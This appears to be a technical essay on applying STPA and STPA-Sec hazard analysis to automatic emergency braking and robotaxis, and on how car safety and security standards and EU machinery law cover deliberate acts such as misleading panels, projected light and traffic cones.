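Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA because older methods mostly look for parts that fail. Engineers using those methods divide a system into components, estimate how likely each is to fail, and combine the results. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that this approach worked for older electromechanical systems but misses accidents in which every part meets its requirements.

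One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software was supposed to switch the engines off when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally also gave false signals while the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When ferries carried the cars across the water, the device disabled them as designed, and drivers had to wait for tow trucks to get them off.

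Leveson attributes such accidents to inadequate control. A controller, which may be a computer, a person or an organisation, has to keep a process within limits. It sends commands, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a process model, which is its information about the state of the process. A controller that is working perfectly can still give a dangerous command if its process model is wrong, and a broken part is only one possible cause of a wrong model.

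### Losses, hazards and the control loop

Automatic emergency braking that reacts to a nonexistent obstacle is a good test case for the method. The analysis below is simplified for illustration and follows the handbook's four steps.

In the first step, engineers list losses and hazards. A loss can be anything that matters to someone with a stake in the system, including injury, damage or a failed mission. For the emergency brake, the main losses are injury and damage to vehicles. A hazard, in STPA, is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. The brake has at least two:

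- H1: The car gets too close to an object ahead to stop in time.
- H2: The car slows sharply although nothing ahead requires it.

"Radar failure" does not belong on this list, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. A lorry following too closely does not belong either, because the car's designers can't control the lorry and instead assume that it is there.

The choice of losses determines what the analysis can find. If a robotaxi company lists only injuries, a car stopped behind a traffic cone does not count as a loss. If it also lists lost journeys and blocked fire engines, its engineers have to examine the commands that keep the car stopped.

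The second step is to draw the control structure. Here a brake controller sends commands to the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and a camera and a radar supply feedback about the road. The driver supervises the controller and can override it. The diagram shows functions rather than cables and chips, so engineers can draw it before they have designed the parts. Leveson and Thomas note that these diagrams typically leave out purely physical relationships, such as the distance between objects. A person at the roadside therefore doesn't appear in the diagram but can change what the sensors measure.

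### Unsafe commands to the brakes

In the third step, engineers take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. They consider four types.

| Type | Unsafe command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller doesn't command braking when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane | H1 |
| Given | The controller commands hard braking when the lane ahead is clear | H2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | In a clear lane, the controller commands hard braking before warning the driver, who could have overridden it | H2 |
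| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller continues to command hard braking after an obstacle has left the lane | H2 |

Leveson and Thomas describe these four types as provably complete. That is plausible, since a command is either absent or present, and if present it can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the list of unsafe commands can still be incomplete, because analysts have to think of each situation in which a command would be unsafe.

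The wording of the situation has to describe the actual state of the road, not the controller's process model. "The controller commands hard braking when the lane ahead is clear" does this, and it is true whatever the cause. "The controller brakes when it wrongly detects a vehicle" would break the handbook's rules because it includes a cause.

STPA is also a worst-case method, so engineers must keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists or the situation is rare. In HARA, by contrast, a sticker attack can receive no grade if the driving situation is rare enough.

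### Three causes and one constraint

The fourth step is to find scenarios that explain why the controller would give an unsafe command. For hard braking in a clear lane, possible causes include a fault, a functional insufficiency and an attack.

| Cause | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Fault | A chip in the radar fails, and the radar reports an obstacle in the lane |
| Functional insufficiency | On a bend, the camera's software classifies a road sign as a vehicle in the lane |
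| Attack | Someone projects a pattern of light that makes the camera report an obstacle in the lane |

In all three, the controller's process model contains an obstacle that doesn't exist, and the controller responds to it as designed. An aircraft's automatic brakes, the handbook's main example, may fail to act on landing for a similar mix of reasons: a wheel-speed sensor has broken, the wheels slide on a wet runway without spinning fast enough, or an adversary spoofs the wheel speed.

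To get a safety constraint, engineers turn the unsafe command around: the controller must not command hard braking when the lane ahead is clear. No perception system could obey this every time, so the handbook also allows constraints on what happens after a hazard has arisen. One for the emergency brake might read:

If the car brakes hard in a clear lane, it must release the brakes before the vehicle behind can hit it.

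The time available depends on the traffic. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, with 30 metres between them. The first brakes for τ seconds, losing 8 metres per second of speed every second, and then holds its new speed. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard until the speeds match. The remaining gap, in metres, is

30 − 8τ × 1.5 = 30 − 12τ.

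If the first car releases its brakes after half a second, 24 metres remain between the cars. If it brakes for 2.5 seconds, no gap remains, and if it brakes to a standstill, the second car hits it with a speed difference of about 43 km/h. A driver following at only 10 metres would hit the first car if it braked for more than about 0.8 seconds.

One way to satisfy the constraint is to continue hard braking beyond half a second only if the camera and the radar both place an obstacle in the lane. If the radar chip fails, the camera doesn't confirm the obstacle. If the camera's software misreads the sign, the radar locates the sign beside the lane. The pattern of light produces no radar echo. The brakes release in all three cases, so the engineers need only one constraint and one check.

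However, the check will release the brakes too soon if only one sensor detects a real pedestrian, and this is another unsafe command of the fourth type. Engineers should notice the conflict because both constraints apply to the same command, but STPA does not determine which error is preferable. The handbook advises against writing a particular solution into a constraint this early, since a better one may exist.

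### Whether intent matters

Leveson and William Young, a US Air Force officer, extended the method to security as STPA-Sec. They argue that safety and security engineers both aim to prevent losses, and differ mainly in whether the losses they work on are intentional. Investigators may never establish intent, and it doesn't change what a system has to withstand. An air-defence crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy may fire on it, whether the correct information was lost by accident or falsified by an opponent.

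Young and Leveson also argue that a company has far more control over its own product's weaknesses than over who attacks it. They add that a short list of unacceptable losses is easier to work from than a list of every possible threat, and that a constraint can stop an attack nobody foresaw. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes the method's focus as controlling vulnerabilities instead of avoiding threats.

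STPA-Sec keeps the first three steps of STPA and adds deliberate causes to the fourth. Leveson and Thomas present this as a small addition. Engineers who are examining how feedback, a command or an algorithm could go wrong also ask how an adversary could cause the failure.

Working back from an unsafe command works well for the emergency brake, up to a point. Engineers who started from "hard braking when the lane ahead is clear" would want protection against false obstacles even if they had never heard of light-based attacks.

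But an attacker, unlike a road sign, can adapt after the manufacturer adds the second sensor. The attacker might look for an object that deceives both sensors, or interfere with one so that the brakes release for a real pedestrian. To find these scenarios, engineers have to ask what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and a general reminder to consider adversaries does little to help them answer.

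*Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several limitations of the security extension STPA-Sec, found while analysing the battery management system of a hybrid car. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) calls these limitations significant and adds that fault-tree-style diagrams showing both faults and threats help engineers understand some of an attacker's goals, though they represent dependencies poorly. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) cites a comparison, on autonomous vehicles, of STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, another joint safety and security method. In that comparison, STPA-Sec was stronger on social and organisational causes, while CHASSIS focused more on what attackers and careless users might do.

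Intent therefore seems to matter little when engineers decide which commands are dangerous, but it matters much more when they look for causes, and most when they judge whether a defence will last.

### Variants that say more about the attacker

Several later variants give engineers more guidance in the fourth step. The study of the hybrid car's battery added prompts such as tampered feedback and deliberate congestion of the feedback path. STPA-SafeSec adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure onto real components. The mapping helps because attackers target particular sensors and networks, which the abstract diagram omits.

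*UniSTPA* (2025) describes an extension of STPA-SafeSec that uses STRIDE, a standard list of threat types that includes spoofing, tampering and denial of service. The extension also adds a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to estimate risk numerically. Another method, *SAFE and Secure*, includes a model of the adversary and separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause. Engineers can then plan for a false distance reading, for example, before they know whether a fault or an attacker produced it.

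The order of the analyses may also matter. In the usual combination of STPA and STPA-Sec, engineers analyze security after safety, and *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* examines whether they would find more safety risks by analyzing security first. Safety and security constraints can also conflict. For instance, a rule that the brake controller must discard unverified sensor data might delay braking for a real obstacle. Pekaric and colleagues mention an approach that combines STPA with a US government guide to security risks to detect such conflicts automatically.

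These additions probably help most with attacks on signals and software. An engineer using a list of threats to data could easily miss a cardboard box beside the road, because the box doesn't tamper with anything. A list of threats also doesn't show what an attacker will try after the next design change, so engineers have to repeat the fourth step whenever they add a defence.

### Comparisons with other methods

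Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, do not support that claim. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component of a system could fail. One researcher applied STPA to a collision avoidance system that warns the driver and then brakes. A second researcher later applied FMEA to the same system without having reviewed the STPA results. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA identified 21. The paper's detailed list shows 11 hazards found only with STPA and 8 found only with FMEA, although a diagram in the same paper gives the first figure as nine. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods give similar results, although STPA described causes in more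 detail.

STPA and FMEA gave different results for false obstacles. STPA alone revealed three hazards in which a false signal makes the car brake unnecessarily, but the listed causes were malfunctions and incomplete process models, not a confusing object beside the road. An attacker who pretends to be a measuring device appeared only in the FMEA results. This attack had the lowest priority of all 21 hazards because the researchers considered it very improbable. FMEA multiplies scores from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, which gave 5 × 1 × 3 = 15.

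The study covered one system, and a different person applied each method, so some of the differences in results may come from the people rather than the methods. It also used STPA without the security extension. Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, assessed the four methods on automatic emergency braking and discussed combining them. The results from Sulaman's team also support combining methods.

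*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) tests whether STPA can find the triggering conditions of functional insufficiencies. It analyses a single hazard, a driverless car getting too close to a pedestrian, and considers two cases. The car either fails to stop for someone in its lane or leaves its lane towards someone nearby.

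| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe commands found | 14 |
| Unsafe commands analysed further | 12 |
| Loss scenarios | 103 |
| Scenarios relevant to functional insufficiencies | 55 |
| Triggering conditions | 18 |

The two commands they set aside involved human errors in remote driving. Most of the 48 scenarios they later discarded concerned faults, such as failures in control units or communication networks. A single analysis had therefore identified both faults and insufficiencies, much as Leveson's theory predicts.

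Some of the 18 conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions. The conditions included low sun and a dirty vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues did not look for attacks, but a security team could start from their list and mark the conditions that a person could create, which would include dirt on a car's sensors but exclude low sun.

Graubohm and colleagues had to extend the method because they found the handbook's instructions for the fourth step too vague to lead reliably to triggering conditions. They also stress that STPA does not identify hazards, so engineers have to supply them at the start, which is harder for driverless cars than for established machines. They disagree with other researchers who had criticised the method as haphazard brainstorming, since each scenario follows from a particular unsafe command. However, they consider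 it an open question whether anyone can check that an analysis was thorough or apply the method to a much larger problem.

### Missing probabilities and missing scenarios

STPA does not estimate the probability of a crash. Leveson and Thomas consider this a strength, because calculated failure rates assume that failures occur at random, and errors by software and people do not. They cite an aircraft battery that its manufacturer expected to vent once in 10 million flight hours; two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. An attacker's choices are not random either. But a manufacturer with 103 scenarios and a limited budget has to decide which to address first. Engineers can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but this does not separate the many car scenarios that lead to the same loss, an injury. The variant with a Bayesian network does produce probabilities, but they are only as accurate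 as the ones entered into it.

STPA also cannot prove that an analysis is complete. Young and Leveson accept this because no formal model covers a whole system and everything that might happen to it. If Graubohm's team had forgotten early on that a car can also endanger pedestrians by leaving its lane, they would have missed every scenario that begins that way. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This should help, but only with gaps inside the control structure that the engineers have drawn.

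Neural networks also make the analysis harder, because the handbook distinguishes a faulty process model from a faulty rule for choosing commands, and a trained network may have no separate part for either. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, and says engineers must reinterpret the method's steps for these controllers. *UniSTPA* adds that earlier studies mostly examined separate modules of conventional driving systems, not systems in which one network handles everything from camera image to driving decision.

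STPA also doesn't show that a car meets its constraints. The handbook's sample constraints for aircraft brakes leave the time limits to be determined. The emergency brake's half-second limit came from assumptions about following distance and reaction time. The manufacturer would have to test the finished car with a disabled radar, a misleading sign and a pattern of light, and measure how long it takes to release the brakes each time.

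## What the car safety and security standards cover and leave out

Engineers using STPA can treat a fault, a misread sign and an attack as causes of the same unsafe command. The car industry covers them in separate standards: ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. Someone who sets up a striped panel beside a road to make cars brake doesn't cause a fault or break into a computer, so it isn't clear which standard applies. The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 are broad enough to include the panel, but they fit less well when someone traps a robotaxi with a cone, and poorly when a pedestrian steps out knowing the car will give way.

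### How the standards divide the work

Near the start of ISO 21448, ISO lists possible causes of dangerous events and the standards that deal with them. These rows, in shortened form, bear on deliberate acts:

| Cause of the dangerous event | Standard |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical or electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
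| An attack exploiting "vehicle security vulnerabilities" | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The vehicle's surroundings, such as other road users, passive infrastructure and weather | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |

The rows overlap. The panel is part of the car's surroundings, but setting it up to make cars brake may also be an attack on a vulnerability. The exclusions in ISO 21448 don't settle which row applies. The standard excludes "cybersecurity threats", a term missing from its list of definitions. It also excludes deliberate actions that "clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls "feature abuse".

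### Misuse and abuse

ISO defines misuse as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". Direct misuse can cause dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car doesn't react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or its outcome worse, as when a driver who should be supervising the car falls asleep. Manufacturers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse of both kinds. The definition leaves out deliberate alterations to the system and any use intended to cause harm.

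This distinction works fairly well for drivers. Someone who dozes off is misusing the car, while someone who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand is probably abusing it. The distinction is harder to apply to people outside the car. Someone who puts a cone in front of a robotaxi isn't using the robotaxi in any ordinary sense, so can hardly violate its intended use. Yet ISO's table includes misuse by "other road participants", which suggests that people outside a car can misuse it too.

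The meaning of abuse has also widened. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, feature abuse meant an intentional alteration to the system's operation. Placing a cone on the road alters nothing inside the car, so it probably would not have counted as abuse. The 2022 wording refers to deliberate actions in general, which makes it easier for a manufacturer to argue that the standard does not cover the cone.

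### Three deliberate acts

ISO 21448 covers the stereo camera weakness that the striped panel exploits. A slatted fence can trigger the same weakness by accident, and the standard's definition of a triggering condition does not depend on how the condition came about. Engineers who follow the standard should therefore look for this weakness, but it is unclear whether they must also consider someone who sets up a panel on purpose.

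The answer affects how serious the weakness appears. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that engineers first evaluate a SOTIF hazard by its severity and controllability, without the exposure score used in HARA. A rare situation therefore isn't excluded at the start. But frequency can matter later, when the company decides how much risk is acceptable. ISO's example is a limit of one accident per set number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. To show that it meets such a limit, a company might aim for an endurance run of a certain number of hours without dangerous behaviour, but a panel that nobody has set up yet can't affect the result.

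The use of traffic cones is harder to classify. The protesters in San Francisco wanted to stop robotaxis, not to injure anyone, so the exclusion for use intended to cause harm doesn't apply. But a manufacturer could call their deliberate act feature abuse, or argue that the car stopped as intended. Harm in ISO 21448 means injury to people, so a blocked ambulance counts as harm only if the delay makes a patient worse.

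A robotaxi company still can't ignore the cone altogether. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance when it can lead to safety hazards, so the company has to consider what the car does while it waits for a remote operator to respond. That work will help no matter who placed the cone.

The pedestrian who steps out is the easiest of the three cases to include. ISO's table lists other road users both as part of the surroundings and as possible misusers. The pedestrian alters nothing and intends no harm, and the car detects the person and brakes as designed. The danger comes from the vehicle behind, or from repeated hard stops with passengers aboard. If the designers assumed that people would be as wary of a robotaxi as of a human driver, the specification may be incomplete. If the pedestrian stops the car so that an accomplice can attack a passenger, the car faces the same scene, but the intent to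 cause harm puts the act outside the definition of misuse.

| Act | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped panel set up to cause braking | Does not apply, as there is no fault | Covers the weakness; unclear about deliberate placement | Fits the definitions |
| Cone placed to trap a robotaxi | Does not apply | Covers cones in traffic; this one may be feature abuse | Fits if the loss of the driving function counts |
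| Pedestrian who relies on the car to yield | Does not apply | Applies unless the pedestrian intends harm | Fits poorly |

### Whether the security standard closes the gap

*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". Its first example is "Missing requirement or specification", which closely resembles an insufficiency of specification. A performance insufficiency also fits the definition. A weakness becomes a vulnerability if someone can exploit it through an attack path, meaning a set of deliberate actions. None of these definitions requires the attacker to touch any electronics.

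The striped panel fits every step of the standard's chain.

| Term | Meaning, in shortened form | The striped panel |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something that has value | The car's estimates of distance |
| Cybersecurity property | A quality worth protecting, such as integrity or availability | The integrity of those estimates |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone can exploit | The software accepts a match although others fit almost as well |
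| Attack path | Deliberate actions that carry out the threat | Someone sets up the panel |
| Threat scenario | A possible cause of damage to the protected property | A repeating pattern produces a false near distance |
| Damage scenario | An adverse consequence for a road user | The car brakes hard and the vehicle behind hits it |

ISO/SAE 21434 applies to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, including their components and interfaces. This scope defines what a manufacturer has to protect and doesn't limit the tools an attacker may use. An attack that uses a panel beside the road is therefore within scope, even though the panel is not part of the car, because the camera and the computer behind it are. Pavlitska and colleagues read the standard this way when they rated a sticker on another vehicle as a threat.

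The standard can also apply to the cone, though the case is harder to make. A cone that keeps a robotaxi from moving makes its driving function unavailable, and availability is one of the properties the standard mentions. Because the standard counts the vehicle's owner as a road user, damage can also mean more than injury, so a robotaxi company could include lost journeys in its analysis.

The pedestrian fits the analysis poorly because the car's data are accurate and its driving function is working. To include this case, an analyst would have to treat the ability to finish a journey without interruption as the thing to protect. ISO/SAE International also says the analysis concerns people "with malicious intent", which rarely describes someone crossing the road.

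ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't govern the development of systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, although engineers may take them into account. If a cone makes a robotaxi request remote assistance, part of the problem lies in a system that the standard leaves out. ISO 21448 includes remote assistance but excludes security threats, so neither standard fully covers an attacker who overloads remote assistance staff with requests from trapped cars.

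Even when the security standard applies, the security team may be unable to fix the problem. It can rate the panel as a threat, but the camera software engineers have to change how the car measures distance. ISO/SAE 21434 does require companies to set up communication between cybersecurity and related disciplines, and it suggests that they share information about threats, hazards, and security requirements that conflict with safety requirements.

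The standard's examples of related disciplines are information technology security, functional safety and privacy. They don't include SOTIF, although the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, had already appeared. The list isn't exhaustive, so a careful company would include its SOTIF engineers. But a company that relied on the examples could connect its security team only to the engineers who deal with faults such as failed chips, and leave out the SOTIF engineers, who deal with the system misreading a scene.

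### What newer standards add

Three newer documents cover AI and automated driving, and they treat malicious people quite differently.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in cars. It leaves hazard analysis to those standards and to more specific ones. ISO says the document covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI. Neither this scope nor the table of contents mentions adversarial inputs. A manufacturer could include an altered sign that makes a network give the wrong answer, since that is an inadequate output. But if the vehicle's hazard analysis has excluded attackers, the AI team will have little reason to do so.

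ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), known as ISO/TS 5083, applies to automation levels 3 and 4. It adopts ISO/SAE 21434's definition of cybersecurity and adds a note that this can include "malicious modifications to the driving environment". That describes the striped panel well, and probably the cone. The note supports the broad reading of the security standard, though the committee may have added it because the original definition was too easy to read narrowly. The note's wording is only "can include", so it does not require manufacturers to analyse such acts.

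ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, so it may not cover many of the robotaxis now on the road.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is much broader. It covers reasonably foreseeable abuse as well as misuse, and also physical attacks such as damage to sensors (UL, 2023). Developers have to consider misleading sensor data and the risks that people, including pedestrians and other road users, create through "accidental and malicious physical acts". All three acts therefore fall within UL 4600 if the vehicle is a robotaxi. The standard leaves out detailed information security, apart from a required security plan and some topics specific to autonomous vehicles.

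UL 4600 does not cover automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car, because the driver is responsible for driving. If a striped panel affects such a car, the case falls under the ISO standards instead. UL 4600 also does not cover whether remote human drivers can control a vehicle safely.

Developers using UL 4600 build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. They can exclude a situation from the vehicle's intended operating conditions, but they must then show that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow but may encounter it unexpectedly during a journey. The developer argues that the car can stop in its lane, and that snow is so rare in the area that occasional stops are acceptable.

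The same argument would not work for cones if anyone could use them to stop the car as often as they liked. Malicious acts are in scope, so an assessor would have good grounds to reject the argument. But UL leaves open how much risk society should accept, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about a car that a single cone can stop.

### The next edition of ISO 21448

The revision of ISO 21448 is at an early stage. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a notice from the German standards body, gives 14 October 2025 as the project's start date. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the entry for the new edition, lists 3 July 2026 as the date work began on a draft. The new edition's registered scope excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse in the same words as the 2022 edition. The committee could change this before publication, but nothing in the registered text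 suggests that it plans to.

ISO is also revising the related documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* lists a working draft of the ISO 26262 vocabulary from March 2026. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. One subcommittee is responsible for all these standards and shared the work on ISO/SAE 21434 with a committee from the engineering association SAE International. The subcommittee is therefore well placed to define "cybersecurity threats" consistently and to decide which standard should cover a deliberate change to the road scene.

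### The case for keeping the disciplines apart

There are good reasons not to add every attack to ISO 21448. A SOTIF analysis ends with a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for that judgement. One requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, and another requires its safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. A company can estimate accident rates for these comparisons from driving and simulation, but it has no similar basis for estimating how often people will attack its cars.

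Suppose a company has measured one injury per 100 million kilometres from accidental causes, and its experts guess that attacks will cause between zero and ten more over the same distance. The combined estimate is between one and eleven, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the guess. Keeping the two figures separate keeps the measurement useful, as long as somebody also deals with the attacks.

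Manufacturers also can't be responsible for every deliberate act, and excluding such acts keeps a SOTIF analysis from becoming a list of everything people might do to a car. For example, someone can drop a brick from a bridge onto any car, and no change to the perception software will prevent the damage. But the striped panel, unlike the brick, is dangerous only because of how the car's software interprets it.

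The disciplines also require different skills, and many practitioners want to keep their own methods. The *Technical Guide* (2025) from BSI, the British standards body, reports that safety and security experts are looking for ways to take each other's work into account without changing existing practices. It adds that the fields, working separately, have developed largely incompatible assumptions, so each may overlook a danger or leave it to the other.

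The guide lists several of these assumptions so that teams can challenge them. Security staff may assume that all attacks come through a network, which would leave out both the panel and the cone. Safety and security staff may each assume that the other's work is perfect. A company may treat its safety team's approval as covering security too. BSI recommends a common vocabulary for faults, hazards and attacks. Its guide is about industrial technology in general and gives no figures for how often car makers make these mistakes.

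These arguments support separate ratings more than separate searches for weaknesses. A security researcher who discovers that stripes confuse a stereo camera has also discovered that fences can confuse it, and the SOTIF team needs to know this even if it never considers attackers.

### Attacks as test material for safety

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, propose using this connection more deliberately. They acknowledge that researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, but they connect these attacks with three difficulties in SOTIF: the large number of rare situations, the complexity of automated driving systems, and the uncertainty of AI whose reasoning people cannot follow.

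The most practical suggestion is to use universal adversarial examples, which are patterns that can mislead a network on many different images. Engineers could use them to imitate bad weather or failing sensors, record where the network makes mistakes, and train it on the difficult cases. This would let them search for mistakes directly instead of waiting for them to occur in a test fleet.

The current SOTIF standard doesn't address cybersecurity threats, but it already seems to allow engineers to use a security researcher's striped panel in a track test. ISO lists the injection of potential triggering conditions among its examples of testing, and a condition counts as "potential" until engineers have established that it can contribute to dangerous behaviour.

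The proposal comes from a literature review and has not yet been shown to benefit real vehicles. A pattern designed to confuse a network may not resemble fog or a failing camera closely enough to predict how the car will behave in either. Yan and Yin describe a trade-off between resistance to attack and accuracy on normal images, so a network trained too heavily on artificial patterns might miss more pedestrians in ordinary scenes.

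They also recommend methods that guarantee a classifier's answer for any sufficiently small change to an image. In randomized smoothing, the software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common label and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The reported label then stays the same for every change smaller than

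R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In practice the software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

This kind of guarantee suits a weakness that can be triggered accidentally or deliberately, because it doesn't depend on who changed the image or how often it happens. But it covers only small changes. In a greyscale image whose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guarantee covers changes smaller than R ≈ 0.64. A sticker that turns 100 black pixels white changes the image by √100 = 10, about 16 times that limit.

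A more ambitious version of the proposal would treat an attack as a triggering condition. ISO already treats foreseeable direct misuse as a potential triggering condition, so there is a precedent for including human actions. The SOTIF team would examine how the car behaves when someone sets up a panel, and the security team would judge how easily someone could set one up. This resembles the joint workflow from Pavlitska and colleagues, but it would also make clear that the SOTIF team has to correct the weakness.

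For this to become a requirement, ISO would have to narrow its exclusion of cybersecurity threats, perhaps so that it covers only attacks that alter the vehicle's software, electronics or communications. Manufacturers would then have to re-examine their cars when researchers published a new pattern. Under ISO/SAE 21434, security teams are already supposed to monitor for new attack methods, and since 2022 ISO 21448 has had a clause on monitoring safety after cars go on sale. The SOTIF team could add published attacks to the field reports it already reviews.

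## What vehicle and machinery law requires

Standards such as ISO 21448 are often voluntary, but machines sold in the European Union must meet legal safety requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and requires control systems to withstand certain malicious acts by outsiders. This probably covers attacks that exploit a design limit with a printed sign or a pattern of light, because the wording isn't limited to break-ins. However, the regulation excludes cars, ships and aircraft. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) also deals with attacks on AI, but it leaves vehicles and, since July 2026, machinery largely to their own laws.

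### Machines inside and outside the regulation

Under the regulation's broad main definition, a machine is a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a specific application and a drive system other than human or animal effort. Robot arms and driverless warehouse trucks fit this definition. In the preamble, the European Union describes newer machines that learn, move around and may work in unstructured places such as construction sites, and says the regulation should cover the safety risks of new digital technologies.

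The regulation's main exclusions are road vehicles that come under the EU's car-approval law, farm tractors, trains, seagoing ships and other means of transport by air or water. A robotaxi approved as a car is therefore excluded. The regulation still covers machinery mounted on a road vehicle, so the maker of a crane on a lorry must meet the requirements for the crane, but the lorry comes under separate rules.

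The regulation is harder to apply to a delivery robot that drives on the pavement. According to the preamble, it covers road transport that has no specific EU law, such as some e-scooters, but not the risks of travelling on public roads. The same probably applies to a delivery robot that needs no vehicle approval. Its maker would have to consider an attacker who tricks the robot into closing its lid on someone's hand, but perhaps not one who tricks it into driving into traffic. The exception for public roads appears only in the preamble, which explains the regulation but sets no requirements, so it is unclear how far a maker could rely on it.

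### Tampering with software and deceiving sensors

Two of the regulation's requirements address malicious people. Under the first, "protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data on which compliance depends and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not.

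This requirement fits a break-in well, but it fits an attack that uses a pattern of light poorly, because the light doesn't change the software or stored data. The drafters probably had tampering in mind, since the requirement is mostly about connected devices, access to software and modifications. A lawyer could still argue that a false distance reading is corrupted data.

The second requirement is that control systems must withstand operating stresses and outside influences, "including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". This wording does not require the third party to touch the machine or connect to it. A pattern of light is an outside influence, and projecting one to make a robot hit a worker is a malicious attempt.

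The same list of requirements begins with a general duty to design control systems that prevent hazardous situations. It also requires that hardware faults and errors in a control system's logic not lead to such situations. If the car that brakes for no reason counted as machinery, these provisions would apply whether the cause was a failed chip, a misread sign or an object that somebody placed beside the road.

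The second requirement seems to cover physical tricks, such as stickers, as well as hacking, although courts have had no chance to settle the question. It mentions malicious attempts in the same sentence as operating stresses, which are physical. Some evidence suggests that the drafters were thinking more of hackers. The preamble describes malicious third parties as a risk of new digital technologies and mentions other EU cybersecurity laws, and makers can use an EU cybersecurity certificate to show that a machine meets both requirements. But a certificate counts only for the parts of a requirement that it covers, so one for secure software would prove little about whether the machine can handle false distance readings.

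The European Commission's guide to the regulation is not legally binding, but it may influence the answer. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by the compliance software company IBF Solutions, reports that a draft chapter on both requirements appeared on 19 October 2026 and that the Commission's expert group endorsed it on 5 November. The article describes the chapter as about cyber attacks, which slightly favours the narrow reading. In October, the editors of the Commission's guide were still working on the parts about AI-based safety functions and autonomous mobile machines, which matter most for attacks through the surroundings.

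On the broader reading, the two requirements would apply to four acts as follows.

| Act | Protection against corruption | Control systems |
|---|---|---|
| Someone installs altered software on a warehouse robot | Applies | Applies if the act is foreseeable and dangerous |
| Someone uses a pattern of light to make a worker seem farther away | Doubtful | Applies if foreseeable |
| Someone puts up a sign that tells a robot arm to swing towards a worker | Doubtful | Applies if foreseeable |
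| Someone stops a warehouse robot with a cardboard box | Does not apply | Applies only if the stop endangers someone |

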